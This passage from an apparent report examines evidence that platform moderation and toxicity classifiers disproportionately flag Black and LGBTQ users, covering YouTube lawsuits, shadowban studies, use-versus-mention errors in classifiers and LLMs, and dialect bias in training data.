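LGBTQ creators sued first, in 2019, in Divino v. Google. The court ruled that Section 230, a US law that protects platforms from many lawsuits over users' content, blocked their discrimination claims under California law, according to Law Street Media's *Court Stands by Dismissal Ruling in Favor of Google and YouTube*. Their last claim relied partly on YouTube's promise to apply its guidelines to everyone equally. But YouTube apparently added that promise in 2021, and the court held that the company could not have broken it before the suit began, according to Goldman's *Court Finally Rejects “Discrimination”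 Lawsuit Against YouTube*. The creators lost on legal grounds that have little to do with whether YouTube restricted their videos unfairly.

In 2021 the first judge in Newman v. Google, the case brought by Black and Hispanic creators, reasoned that intentional discrimination seemed unlikely because so many of the creators' videos remained available and could still earn advertising money, according to Goldman in *Court Rejects Lawsuit Alleging YouTube Engaged in Racially Biased Content Moderation*. That is a fair argument against a policy of suppressing Black creators, but a poor test for unequal error rates, because most videos would stay up under those too. In the invented example, group B suffered twice as many mistakes per harmless post as group A, yet 98% of its harmless posts remained online.

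By 2023 the case rested mainly on a chart comparing 32 of the creators' restricted videos with 58 unrestricted videos that they attributed to white users. In *Newman v. Google LLC* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the chart because large corporations had posted 26 of the 58 videos, and the creators had no good reason to count those corporations as white. Many pairs also had little in common. For example, the creators matched a video accusing YouTube of sabotage with a tutorial on contacting its support team.

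A few pairs of videos were more alike. YouTube had restricted one plaintiff's boxing videos but not similar ones by other people, and a plaintiff's gruesome Halloween make-up tutorial but not equally graphic ones by white creators. Judge Chhabria still wanted to know how YouTube had treated the same people's other videos. If it had restricted some of the white creators' graphic tutorials and allowed some of the plaintiff's, the comparison would show only that the algorithm was inconsistent.

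The creators chose restricted videos of their own and then looked for unrestricted ones by others, which would produce a contrast even if YouTube restricted both groups equally often. A better test would randomly sample similar videos by Black and white creators and count how many YouTube restricted in each group. The case also provides little evidence about removals, because the creators identified only two specific ones. It mostly concerned Restricted Mode, a setting that schools and others use to hide videos that YouTube has tagged as unsuitable for some audiences.

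### Shadowbans and admitted faults

Evidence about shadowbans is weaker still, since users have to infer them. In a 2022 US survey, people most often inferred their own shadowban from a drop in likes, comments or views (44%), followed by checking from a second account whether their posts were visible (42%).

Professional creators also lose income when fewer people see their posts. *Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (2023) notes that TikTok's fund for creators was open only to people with at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views. Some creators use "algospeak", altered or substitute words meant to get past automated filters. The paper treats the suppression of Black creators as established, but their view counts alone cannot prove it.

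Platforms usually deny suppressing particular groups and blame faults in their software. The Markup's *Demoted, Deleted, and Denied* (2024) lists several such explanations from Instagram. In 2021, the company blamed a global bug after Palestinians who had posted about evictions in the Sheikh Jarrah neighbourhood of Jerusalem found their posts and accounts blocked. Outsiders can rarely tell whether such explanations are true.

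Users have some reason for distrust. Ungless and colleagues cite internal TikTok documents, published by the German news site Netzpolitik in 2019, which showed that moderators had deliberately limited the reach of videos because disabled people appeared in them. The documents are not evidence of a similar policy on race.

TikTok has also admitted two faults that affected Black users. In 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder, posts tagged #BlackLivesMatter and #GeorgeFloyd appeared to have no views. TikTok apologised, but said that only the displayed count was wrong, that the fault also affected unrelated tags such as #cat, and that people were still watching the videos. In 2021 a Black creator showed that TikTok's Creator Marketplace, where companies find creators to advertise their products, rejected profile text such as "Black Lives Matter" but accepted phrases supporting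 white supremacy. TikTok apologised again and blamed a badly configured hate speech filter. These false positives could have lost Black creators work, but they affected advertising profiles and not the reach of videos.

A careful test of suppression has to compare many accounts, and even then the analysis can mislead. In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) tested whether TikTok showed one side of three political disputes to fewer people. They recorded the views of 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts every hour for almost four weeks in April 2026. When they treated each hourly reading as separate evidence, the gap between the sides looked overwhelming, with a calculated probability of less than 1 in 10^140 of arising by chance.

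But readings of the same video an hour apart are almost identical, and videos from one account share an audience. Taking hundreds of readings from one unpopular account is like interviewing the same person hundreds of times. When Ibrahim and Girmay gave each account a single value, they found no significant gap. They then assigned the accounts to the two sides at random, so no real political difference could exist. Counting every reading still produced a significant difference 95% of the time, compared with about 4% when counting each account once.

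The same mistake could affect a comparison of Black and white creators, especially if a few accounts contributed most of the videos. But the study did not examine race or gender, and it had too few accounts to rule out a modest penalty even for politics. It could rule out only a difference large enough that a randomly chosen account from one side would outperform one from the other about three times in four. It also measured views per follower, which cannot show whether a platform limited a video or the audience was not interested in it.

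Ibrahim and Girmay also describe a study by Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes that repeatedly tested about 25,000 US Twitter accounts for shadowbans, which were rare and mostly affected accounts that behaved like bots. This is evidence against widespread shadowbanning on Twitter at the time, but even with a low overall rate, a small group could have been shadowbanned more often.

### The records that would settle the question

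Meta acknowledged in 2021 that it lacked the data to tell whether users' experiences differed by race. Without collecting data on race, "we can't actually answer that question one way or another", said Roy Austin, then its vice-president for civil rights, according to MPR News' *Facebook will examine whether it treats Black users differently* (2021).

The following year the company began inviting US Instagram users to state their race in a voluntary survey. Meta's *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people’s privacy* (2022) explains how the company could use the answers without seeing them. A survey firm stores each answer under a random number and splits it into fragments that reveal nothing on their own. An answer coded as 1 might become 8, −12 and 5, which add up to 1. The firm gives the fragments to different universities. Meta knows which account belongs to each random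 number but not what the person answered. It calculates a measure for each account, such as a classifier's score, and sends the encrypted results to the universities. They total the results for each racial group, add a little random noise to protect individuals, and return only the totals.

Meta could use this method to calculate a false positive rate for each group by counting the group's harmless posts and how many of those it removed. The same calculation would work for trans users if enough of them were willing to answer a similar survey about gender.

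Deciding which posts are harmless takes the most work. If moderation removed 0.1% of one group's harmless posts and 0.2% of another's, reviewers would need to examine roughly 23,500 harmless posts from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Meta could avoid most of that work. Its reviewers already recheck samples of removed posts to measure precision, and Meta could sort their verdicts by the author's group to estimate how many harmless posts each group lost. Since nearly all posts are harmless, it could then divide that estimate by the total number of posts the group wrote. The reviewers should not know who wrote each post unless the rules make that relevant, and people outside the company should check a sample of their verdicts.

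Other records would help to locate the cause. For each removal, Meta would need to record whether software or a user flag prompted it, whether a person reviewed it and what happened on appeal. Meta would need the same records for account suspensions, plus the earlier posts that counted against the user, because the strongest evidence about Black users concerns accounts. For shadowbans, the essential records are any instruction to show a post to fewer people and how often the ranking system offered that post to users. A low view count could then be traced either to the platform or to people who saw the post and scrolled past it.

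Outside researchers cannot assemble these records without the platforms, although European law now lets some of them request data. *An Update on Meta's Civil Rights Progress* (Austin, 2023) lists staff training, a new dataset for testing AI models and fairer delivery of housing advertisements, but gives no removal rates by race. Austin left Meta in January 2025 (Axios, 2025). The precision figures Meta published for 2025 and 2026 are still averages for each platform. The Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, is now examining for the first time the company's approach to disabling accounts, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. The Board could use that review to ask for the rate of wrongful suspensions in each group.

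## Why posts about experiencing racism are flagged

Haimson and colleagues could not see the posts about racism that their Black participants described losing. In *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online*, Lee, Gligoric and colleagues (2024) studied real posts from a neighbourhood-based social media platform, where some users describe being targets of racism. Five widely used moderation algorithms from major online platforms, including the newest large language models of the time, flagged the posts describing these experiences as toxic disproportionately often, and so did human users.

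People and software erred in the same direction. If only the software had erred, a platform could have relied more on its users' reports, as Meta now does. However, a flag from an algorithm does not mean that the post was removed.

Whether posts about racism are flagged disproportionately depends on what they are compared with. *Won't you be my neighbor?* (Lee, 2023), the doctoral dissertation of the article's first author, drew on millions of posts and found that both algorithms and people censored disclosures of racial discrimination more than "negative race-neutral" disclosures, in which people describe bad experiences unrelated to race. For example, one person might write that a neighbour shouted a racial insult at them, and another that a neighbour shouted at them over a parking space.

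### Tone, topic or quotation

Lee compared accounts of racism with accounts of other bad experiences. A toxicity classifier may simply react to upset people, so a comparison with all other posts would have shown very little. Lee's comparison removes much of that problem, but it does less to control for intensity of emotion, since a racial insult may provoke angrier writing than a dispute over parking.

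The comparison also does not control for topic. Race-neutral posts do not discuss race, so the gap could come from identity terms in the posts about racism. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) found that five moderation services were more likely to suppress identity-related speech than other speech. The gap could also come from quotation, if people who describe racism quote more offensive remarks than people who describe parking disputes. Four invented posts separate the effects of identity terms and quotation.

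| Invented post | Bad experience | Names a racial group | Repeats an insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour told me today that renters are all thieves. | Yes | No | Yes |
| A neighbour told me today that Black people are all thieves. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A neighbour followed me round the shop today because I'm Black. | Yes | Yes | No |
| A neighbour told me today that Black families built this street. | No | Yes | No |

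If a classifier flags only the second post, neither mentioning a racial group nor repeating an insult is enough by itself to trigger a flag. If it flags the second and third, the likely cause is the combination of race and bad news, and training the classifier to recognize quotation would not help the person who wrote the third. Lee's comparison shows that disclosures of racism are flagged more often than other complaints, which is what matters to the people who write them, but an engineer trying to fix the problem needs to compare posts like these to find the cause.

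Some of the flagged disclosures may also have broken a rule, for instance by insulting the neighbour in return. BuzzFeed News' *Nextdoor Says It Supports Black Lives Matter* describes an Oakland woman who was suspended from Nextdoor, a neighbourhood platform, for 48 hours after she called out "racists on Nextdoor". The volunteers who flagged her comment cited a rule about keeping conversations civil. According to Nextdoor, such volunteers are neighbours who vote on reported posts. Her comment is a borderline case because it criticised other users instead of recounting an incident. But people who complain about parking are also tempted to insult their neighbours, so Lee's comparison partly answers this objection too.

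### Using an insult and mentioning it

People who report a racist remark often have to repeat it. Philosophers distinguish using words to say something from mentioning them, which means talking about the words themselves or reporting that someone else said them. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. In the earlier example, the customer used a sentence about Black people to insult them, and the shop worker mentioned it to report what had happened to her.

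The banana example comes from *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), which tests the suspected mechanism directly. NLP, or natural language processing, is the field that builds software for handling human language. Three of the five researchers also worked on the neighbourhood study, so the two papers are not independent.

The researchers used pairs of texts in which one makes a hateful or false statement and the other is counterspeech, which answers or condemns such statements. In one pair, the first text claims that Jews are born greedy, and the second repeats the claim to trace it to medieval stereotypes. Across 1,826 pairs, the longest run of words that the two texts shared averaged 3.4 words. Experts had written the answers to hate speech specifically to counter it, so every answer that a system flagged as hateful counted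 as a false positive.

| System | Counterspeech wrongly flagged as hate | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen HateBERT | 24.4% | 77.8% |
| Perspective, identity attack score | 21.1% | 33.3% |
| Perspective, toxicity score | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| RoBERTa hate speech model | 17.8% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| Perspective, insult score | 4.4% | 61.1% |

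Perspective's toxicity score flagged one in five answers to hateful statements. ToxiGen HateBERT, an openly available classifier, flagged 22% of the hateful statements and 24% of the answers, so its flags did not help tell the two apart in these texts. Perspective's insult score wrongly flagged the fewest answers, but only because it flagged very few texts of any kind.

The test was small. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/90, which suggests that the test used about 90 answers and 90 hateful statements. If so, GPT-4 produced eight false positives and Perspective's toxicity score produced eighteen. The margins of error are about 5 and 7.5 percentage points, so the table is better evidence of a difference between older classifiers and GPT-4 than of an exact ranking.

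Quotation marks did not keep answers from being flagged. GPT-4 flagged 28.6% of answers to hate speech that contained quotation marks and 7.2% of those that didn't. That is probably two of seven against six of 83, so chance could explain the gap. But the researchers found the same pattern in answers to misinformation (25.0% and 9.8%), where chance is a less likely explanation. They suggest that people who quote word for word tend to repeat harsher language because the quotation marks distance them somewhat from it. A Black user who quotes a racist's exact words may therefore be more likely to have a post flagged than one who paraphrases.

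### Does confusion about mention cause the errors?

Gligorić and colleagues also asked the language models directly whether each text used the problematic words or mentioned them. GPT-4 misclassified 20% of the replies to hate speech as uses. Across replies to hate speech and misinformation, it wrongly flagged as harmful 15.8% of those it had mistaken for uses, compared with 4.5% of those it had recognised as mentions.

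This fits the theory, but a badly written or ambiguous answer could lead a model to get both questions wrong without one mistake causing the other. The second figure also shows that GPT-4 sometimes correctly identified a text as quoting harmful words and flagged it anyway.

Changing the instructions gives stronger evidence of a cause, because the model and the texts stay the same. The researchers defined use and mention for GPT-4 and told it that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful. This reduced the false positive rate on answers to hate speech from 8.9% to 5.4%. Worked examples alone reduced it to 5.0%. A prompt that combined both and asked the model to reason step by step reduced it to 1.6%, though some of that last improvement may come from the added reasoning and not from teaching the model about mention.

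The full prompt also lowered the share of hateful statements that GPT-4 caught, from 80.0% to 77.6%. In a batch of 1,000 answers and 1,000 hateful statements, it would prevent about 73 wrongful flags and miss about 24 more hateful statements. If a platform had more than three hateful statements for every answer, the additional misses would outnumber the wrongful flags prevented. Whether the prompt would still be worth using depends on how much more harm it does to leave up a hateful statement than to remove an answer to one.

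People may also learn to disguise attacks as quotations. A racist could write "Someone told me Black people are all thieves. Interesting." Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that people can use mention to hide their real intention, and that people disagree about whether some slurs are acceptable even in quotation. Thakur (2026), in *How the Supreme Court and Big Tech Both Weaponize 'Race-Neutrality'*, points out that platforms' hate speech policies depend heavily on intent, which is hard for people to judge and even harder for machines. Exempting every quotation would avoid the need to judge intent, but it would also allow attacks disguised as quotations.

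### Testimony is harder than rebuttal

Someone describing their day may not say that a hateful claim is wrong, as an expert answering it usually would. The shop worker wrote that she smiled, finished her shift and cried in the car, but she never stated that Black people are not thieves. An attentive human reader knows what she thinks of the remark, although no single word of her post expresses disagreement.

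That could make her post harder for a model than the texts Gligorić and colleagues used. In their study, models did better with replies to misinformation that contained blunt words such as "fake", "lies" and "misleading", and worse with replies that politely corrected a claim about vaccines. If the same is true of posts about racism, a restrained account would be more likely to be wrongly removed than an explicit denunciation. Gligorić and colleagues did not test restrained accounts of racism, so this remains a prediction.

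Research on everyday racism is more relevant to the shop worker's case. Rho (2024) compares racial microaggressions ("acts"), which are racist acts whose offence is not always obvious, with posts in which Black users recall experiencing them ("recalls"). For example, "You're too pretty for a Black girl" is an act, while "He said I was too pretty for a Black girl, and everyone laughed" would be a recall.

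*Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (Gunturi, 2023), an earlier thesis from the same project, describes a collection of 2,000 acts and 1,264 recalls from sites such as Reddit and Tumblr. Black workshop participants helped to check the labels, and their judgement was final where other labellers disagreed. Both kinds of post discuss appearance, criminality, ability, personality and sexual stereotypes, often use "I" and "me", and refer to other groups as outsiders. Writers use these features to demean Black people in acts, and to describe discomfort and look for support in recalls.

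Despite this overlap, neural language models distinguished acts from recalls with 95.4% accuracy. Models that relied on counts of words and short phrases were less accurate. The text therefore usually contains enough information for software to make the distinction without knowing who the author is.

However, the models are unlikely to reach 95% accuracy on a real platform. Always guessing "act" would have been right for 61% of this collection, and the models only had to choose between "act" and "recall". A moderation system also has to handle jokes, football arguments, song lyrics and every other kind of post. The researchers found posts partly by searching for particular terms, so the models may have learned cues that would be useless elsewhere. The result does show that a model can learn to tell acts from recalls when it is trained on examples of both. A general toxicity classifier may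 have had few correctly labelled recalls to learn from.

### One remark, three readers

Suppose a Black man writes on a neighbourhood site: "I was unlocking my own front door when the man across the street shouted that Black people always bring crime here. I have lived in this house for eleven years."

A simple word-based classifier gives every word a weight, learned from labelled posts, and adds the weights up. In this invented case, it starts at −2 and adds 1.2 for "Black", 0.5 for "people", 0.6 for "always" and 1.5 for "crime". The shouted remark alone totals 1.8, which the standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−total), converts to a score of 0.86. The other words in the post lower the total by only 0.3, so the whole post scores 0.82. With a threshold of 0.8, the classifier flags both the insult and the post reporting it.

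Because this classifier ignores word order, swapping the two men barely changes the score. "The man across the street was unlocking his own front door when I shouted that Black people always bring crime here" contains nearly the same words, although the author is now the racist. Perspective was more sophisticated and took account of context within a sentence, but its 20% false positive rate on counterspeech suggests that vocabulary still strongly affected its scores.

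A large language model can identify who is speaking. It can attribute the remark after "shouted that" to the man across the street, and recognize that the eleven years are mentioned to show how absurd the accusation is. It might still flag the post, depending on the question it is given. Gligorić and colleagues quote a typical instruction for people who label training data, who must decide whether a text contains "rude, hateful, aggressive, disrespectful, or unreasonable language". The correct answer for this post is yes, because it reports hateful language that someone else shouted. A model that interprets the post correctly and gives that answer will still get it removed, because the question was about the words and not about what the author was doing with them.

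A reviewer hurrying through a long queue could make a different mistake by focusing on "Black people always bring crime". If she knows the software gave the post a high score, she has another reason not to reread the first half of the sentence. She may also stop at "the man across the street" and wonder whether the author is accusing an identifiable neighbour, which some communities forbid. If she chooses "hate speech", the next classifier may learn to repeat her mistake.

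More time would probably help a human moderator, and it may help software too. *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks* (2025) compared people's choices between posts with those of three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4, over nearly 30,000 pairs. The models used more reasoning effort on the kinds of choice that took people longer. Saving money by giving every post the same few seconds or the same small amount of computation is therefore risky, because the posts that need more are probably the ones that quote, joke or report. More effort does not guarantee a correct verdict, particularly if the question is badly worded.

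### Newer models and ordinary posts

OpenAI has replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 several times since Gligorić and colleagues tested them, and Jigsaw is about to close Perspective, so these error rates are for past systems. Larger guard models did better in Sabadin and colleagues' tests, which is consistent with GPT-4's improvement over Perspective.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) found that classifiers could not catch most hateful tweets without also flagging many harmless ones, whatever threshold was used. Trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, with three people judging each tweet. The researchers then tested Perspective, openly available classifiers, and GPT-5.1, which they gave instructions but no examples. GPT-5.1 found a large share of the hateful tweets, but most of what it flagged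 was not hateful.

Hate speech is rare, which explains much of the wrongful flagging. Only 0.29% of tweets were hateful, or 290 in every 100,000. A classifier that caught 80% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 232 hateful tweets and 997 harmless ones, so about four out of five flagged tweets would be harmless. Gligorić and colleagues tested roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, so their results don't show how high this share becomes when hate speech is rare.

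Tonneau and colleagues also looked at which harmless tweets received the highest hate scores. The largest group was offensive tweets that swore or ranted without attacking a protected group, which made up 38% of the tweets in the top 0.5% of scores. Other errors involved tweets that quoted or mentioned hate, unusual spellings, and remarks that depended on context. Classifiers tested on ordinary posts therefore still confuse mentioning hate with expressing it, but they more often wrongly flag people for swearing than for reporting racism.

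The proportions may be different for people who often write about racism. They may quote racists far more than the average user does, and they also have reason to swear about racism. The study did not break down its results by the race of the author, so they don't show how many of the wrongly flagged tweets came from Black users. The study also did not test the kind of prompt that improved GPT-4's results. GPT-5.1 might make few mistakes with such a prompt, even though it made many without one.

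### People who flag, and a guideline that changed their behaviour

Most people can tell that a neighbour who reports an insult is not the person who made it, so confusion between the two doesn't explain why ordinary users flag accounts of racism. Gligorić and colleagues do cite earlier research showing that people, too, have trouble separating someone who mentions a fact from someone who states an opinion. But a simpler explanation is that users of a neighbourhood site may understand a post completely and still want it removed, because they know the accused man, resent the suggestion that their street has a racism problem, or think the site is for things like notices about lost cats.

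Users' flags can also affect what software does later. *Whose Judgments Count?* combined the judgements of 16,221 people in the United States with a simulation of how a platform might use them to remove posts. It concluded that when groups hold different standards for removal, those differences influence the outcome whatever algorithm or institution processes the judgements. If people who dislike discussions of racism do more of the flagging or labelling, their preference can end up in the classifier without anyone at the company choosing to put it there.

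Lee and colleagues reframed the guidelines that people use to decide what belongs on a platform, and this reduced the silencing of racism disclosures by people across the political spectrum. Lee's dissertation calls its own remedy an empathy intervention. New wording might well have no effect on someone motivated by loyalty to an accused neighbour, so its success suggests that at least some people flag these posts because they have misunderstood what the rules are for or haven't considered the author's position.

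The experiment in *Illusory interparty disagreement* makes the political result less surprising. Participants chose to remove posts containing hate speech against Black people in 60.4% of decisions, compared with 54.6% for hate speech against white people. Republicans and Democrats both prioritized removing attacks on Black and Jewish people, though neither party knew how much they agreed. If a guideline separated attacks on Black people from complaints about such attacks, both parties would be applying a view they already hold. However, participants judged hateful posts, not reports of hate, so the link to Lee and colleagues' result is an inference.

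A reframed guideline would appeal to platforms because it costs almost nothing and doesn't require retraining a model. Gligorić and colleagues took a similar approach with GPT-4, changing the prompt but not the model. In both cases, a platform would need to check how the change affects the flagging of genuine abuse. A guideline that makes people more patient with every angry post about race would reduce the flagging of posts about experiencing racism, but it might also leave a few racist posts unflagged.

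### Who writes these posts, and what disappears with them

Removing a post about experiencing racism also affects people who see it happen. In a follow-up experiment by Lee and colleagues, witnessing the suppression of such a post worsened Black Americans' view of the community and of their own place in it. Lee's dissertation similarly found that third-party viewers felt more alienated from the community and the platform. A company that counts the removal as one mistake therefore leaves out its effect on witnesses, who on a neighbourhood site may live on the same street as the author.

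Many people who write about racism were not its target. In *I'm so sick and tired of this*, Yang, Tagore and Foucault Welles (2025) analysed 874 submissions to r/racism, a Reddit forum, and sorted the stories into nine categories by how close the narrator was to the victim and to the perpetrator. In a considerable number, the narrator was a bystander, sometimes to the abuse of a stranger. In many others, the racism happened within the narrator's close circle.

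Posts by bystanders and posts about racist relatives pose different problems for moderation. When a white bystander quotes what a passenger shouted on a bus, telling a classifier the author's race would not help, because the author's identity doesn't show that the words are someone else's. A person writing about a racist uncle may have no one nearby to talk to, which makes the forum more valuable, and the post may repeat remarks that hurt more because they are familiar. Yang and colleagues found that narrators' dilemmas differed by role, and they call for more attention to bystanders and for anti-racist help offline.

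Disclosures can also have public consequences. In 2020 Christian Cooper, a Black birdwatcher, posted on social media about a racial profiling incident in New York's Central Park, and the post drew national attention to the racism that Black people face in everyday life. *Race and Ethnicity in Facebook Images and Text* cites evidence that engaging with antiracism on social media reduces depression and anxiety among Black, white and Hispanic people. It also notes that antiracist posts often use sarcasm, and that racists use sarcasm to disguise their views. A sarcastic post about racism can be even harder to classify than a quotation, because the author appears to be saying the offensive thing herself.

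Meanwhile, the insults often stay up. When Tonneau and colleagues checked their sample five months later, only 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone. Some of those had probably disappeared for reasons unrelated to hate, because harmless tweets disappeared almost as often. These figures come from Twitter shortly before Elon Musk bought it, and other platforms may do better or worse. On Twitter at the time, a user who quoted a racist tweet to complain about it could reasonably have expected the original to stay online.

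Gunturi cites a finding that about 43% of regular Black social media users feel anxious about discussing race publicly online, and describes users who respond by keeping their experiences of racism private. They fear harassment and disbelief from other people as well as moderation, so the figure does not measure the effect of wrongful removals alone.

Others change their wording. Kendra Calhoun, an anthropologist who studies how TikTok users avoid its filters, calls this "linguistic self-censorship" in an interview with Diana Yates of the University of Illinois News Bureau. Calhoun believes that TikTok's moderation of subjects such as race, gender and suicide burdens already marginalised people most. The man who was unlocking his front door could write that a neighbour "said something about my kind of people", which would probably get past a word-based classifier. But his other neighbours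 would be unsure what the man across the street had said, and the platform's records would show no removal.

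## How dialect and identity words raise toxicity scores

A post can get a high toxicity score without quoting an insult or mentioning race. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) showed that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. Speakers of African American English do not hear the second sentence as abuse.

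Studies of toxicity scores look at a post's dialect, its topic or its author's identity, and one is often a poor guide to the others. A Black accountant may write about gardening in standard English, and a white teenager may write "ain't nobody going" to friends. An author's race can affect a Perspective score only through the post's wording.

### Which posts enter the training data

Abuse is rare, so researchers who need thousands of abusive posts usually search for words that abusers use rather than sampling at random. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) examined five collections of labelled tweets, all of which relied at least partly on such searches. One team had searched for ten words and phrases, and another for seventeen. Two more teams used Hatebase, a public dictionary of hate speech terms.

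Davidson helped build one of the Hatebase collections in 2017. Some of its search terms were common in African American English and appeared on Twitter far more often than the other terms, so the search brought in a disproportionate number of tweets in that dialect. Labellers called 19,190 of the 24,783 tweets offensive and another 1,430 hate speech, which left 4,163 harmless examples (17%).

Collecting tweets by keyword search skews the data in other ways too. Hatebase lists "charlie", "bird" and "yankees", which nearly always have innocent meanings, and a simple classifier trained on the 2017 collection learned to treat these words as evidence that a tweet was not hate speech. In another of the five collections, a single user wrote 99% of the tweets labelled racist. A classifier trained on those tweets could appear to detect racism when it had only learned that person's habits.

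In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw studied identity terms using 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Early classifiers trained on these comments gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of comments in the test sample were toxic, so we can estimate how often a comment containing each word was toxic.

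| Term | Toxic comments containing it | All comments containing it | Estimated share of comments with the term that were toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |

"Black" was barely more common in toxic comments than in others, although the count includes uses unrelated to race, such as "black coffee." In these data, the imbalance therefore explains high scores for posts about gay people much better than high scores for posts about Black people. "Transgender" appeared in only about 26 comments, perhaps five of them toxic, so the classifier had very few examples of how people normally use the word.

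To test whether the imbalance caused the errors, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, chosen to supply the missing innocent uses of the affected words. They trained a second classifier with 4,620 random passages instead. They then tested both classifiers on artificial sentences such as "I am a gay person, ask me anything", using 51 identity terms in turn. The chosen passages reduced the variation in false positive rates between terms by 29%, while the random ones increased it by 5%. The missing examples were therefore one cause of the errors, but probably not the only one, since most of the variation remained.

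### How labellers judge dialect

Sap and colleagues compared dialect with labels in two of the Twitter collections, using software that estimates how likely a tweet is to be in African American English. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, African American English had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the 2017 collection and 0.36 with "abusive" in a 2018 collection of about 100,000 tweets. These figures don't prove that the labellers were wrong, because the searches could have picked out unusually rude tweets in that dialect.

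In an experiment in the same paper, three separate groups of online workers judged the same 1,351 tweets, with each tweet judged five times per group. One group saw only the tweet, one saw the tweet and its estimated dialect, and one saw the tweet and the author's probable race, inferred from the dialect. The table gives the share who answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

| What workers saw | Could offend someone | Offensive to the worker |
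|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and estimated dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and author's probable race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Chance could explain the small drop from 26.9% to 23.2%, but not the other three drops. The way the researchers collected the tweets can't explain those three either, because every group judged the same tweets.

However, the workers' instructions also said that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority speaker uses them, and gave examples. A note saying only "African American English" might have had less effect. Sap and colleagues also acknowledge that some workers may have been trying not to seem prejudiced. The experiment shows that labels depend on what labellers know about the speaker, but it has no independent standard for deciding which labels were correct.

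About three-quarters of those workers were white, but Black labellers might not have judged the dialect differently. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts, including five in African American English without any swearing. Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found those five. Only about 13% of participants were Black, so the study could have missed a small difference.

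Participants' beliefs mattered more than their race, but mainly when they rated anti-Black posts. Those who scored higher on a questionnaire measuring racist beliefs were much less likely to rate anti-Black posts as racist (a correlation of −0.57), and very slightly more likely to rate posts in African American English as racist (0.09). Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, which is about a third for the anti-Black posts and less than 1% for the others. Labellers' racist beliefs are therefore a good explanation for missed abuse but a weak one for the dialect penalty, although the paper's abstract presents the two findings together.

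In a second part of the 2021 study, which was closer to ordinary labelling work, 173 people rated 571 posts, some containing swearing or slurs. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters rated each post. Conservative raters found posts in African American English more offensive and more racist. Sap and colleagues suggest that some raters called these posts racist because they recognised the dialect as Black and regarded any sign of race as racist, which would be the same mistake people make when they flag a complaint about racism.

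Choosing labellers for their expertise did not solve the problem. Feminist and anti-racist activists labelled one of the five collections that Davidson and colleagues examined, but a classifier trained on it still flagged tweets in African American English as sexist almost twice as often as other tweets (2.3% compared with 1.2%). In the 2018 collection, 48% of the labellers lived in Venezuela, and its creators did not check how this affected the labels.

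### What classifiers do with other people's tweets

Sap and colleagues trained one classifier on the 2017 collection and another on the 2018 collection. They measured false positive rates on labelled tweets kept out of training. They also ran the classifiers on two large sets of unlabelled tweets, one sorted by estimated dialect and the other by the race that 4,132 Twitter users had reported in a survey. For the unlabelled tweets, the table gives the average probability the classifiers assigned to "offensive" or "abusive".

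| Measure | 2017 collection, "offensive" | 2018 collection, "abusive" |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, African American English | 46.3% | 26.0% |
| False positive rate, white-aligned English | 9.0% | 4.5% |
| Average probability, tweets in African American English | 38.7% | 24.6% |
| Average probability, tweets in white-aligned English | 18.5% | 11.4% |
| Average probability, Black authors | 20.0% | 10.8% |
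| Average probability, white authors | 13.5% | 7.4% |

The average toxicity probability was about twice as high for tweets in African American English as for tweets in "White-aligned" English, meaning wording typical of tweets from mostly white neighbourhoods. When tweets were grouped by the user's race instead of by dialect, the average was about one and a half times as high for Black users as for white users.

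The 46.3% figure covers every tweet that labellers had put in a category other than "offensive", including "hate speech". Some of these errors may have been hateful tweets that the classifier placed in the milder category, which would not be wrongful flags. Nobody labelled the tweets behind the probabilities in the lower rows, so the gaps show unequal errors only if tweets in each dialect are equally toxic on average, which the researchers state as an assumption.

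The classifiers also made the opposite error more often for white-aligned English. The classifier trained on the 2017 collection labeled 7.9% of offensive or hateful tweets in white-aligned English as harmless, compared with 1.1% of those in African American English.

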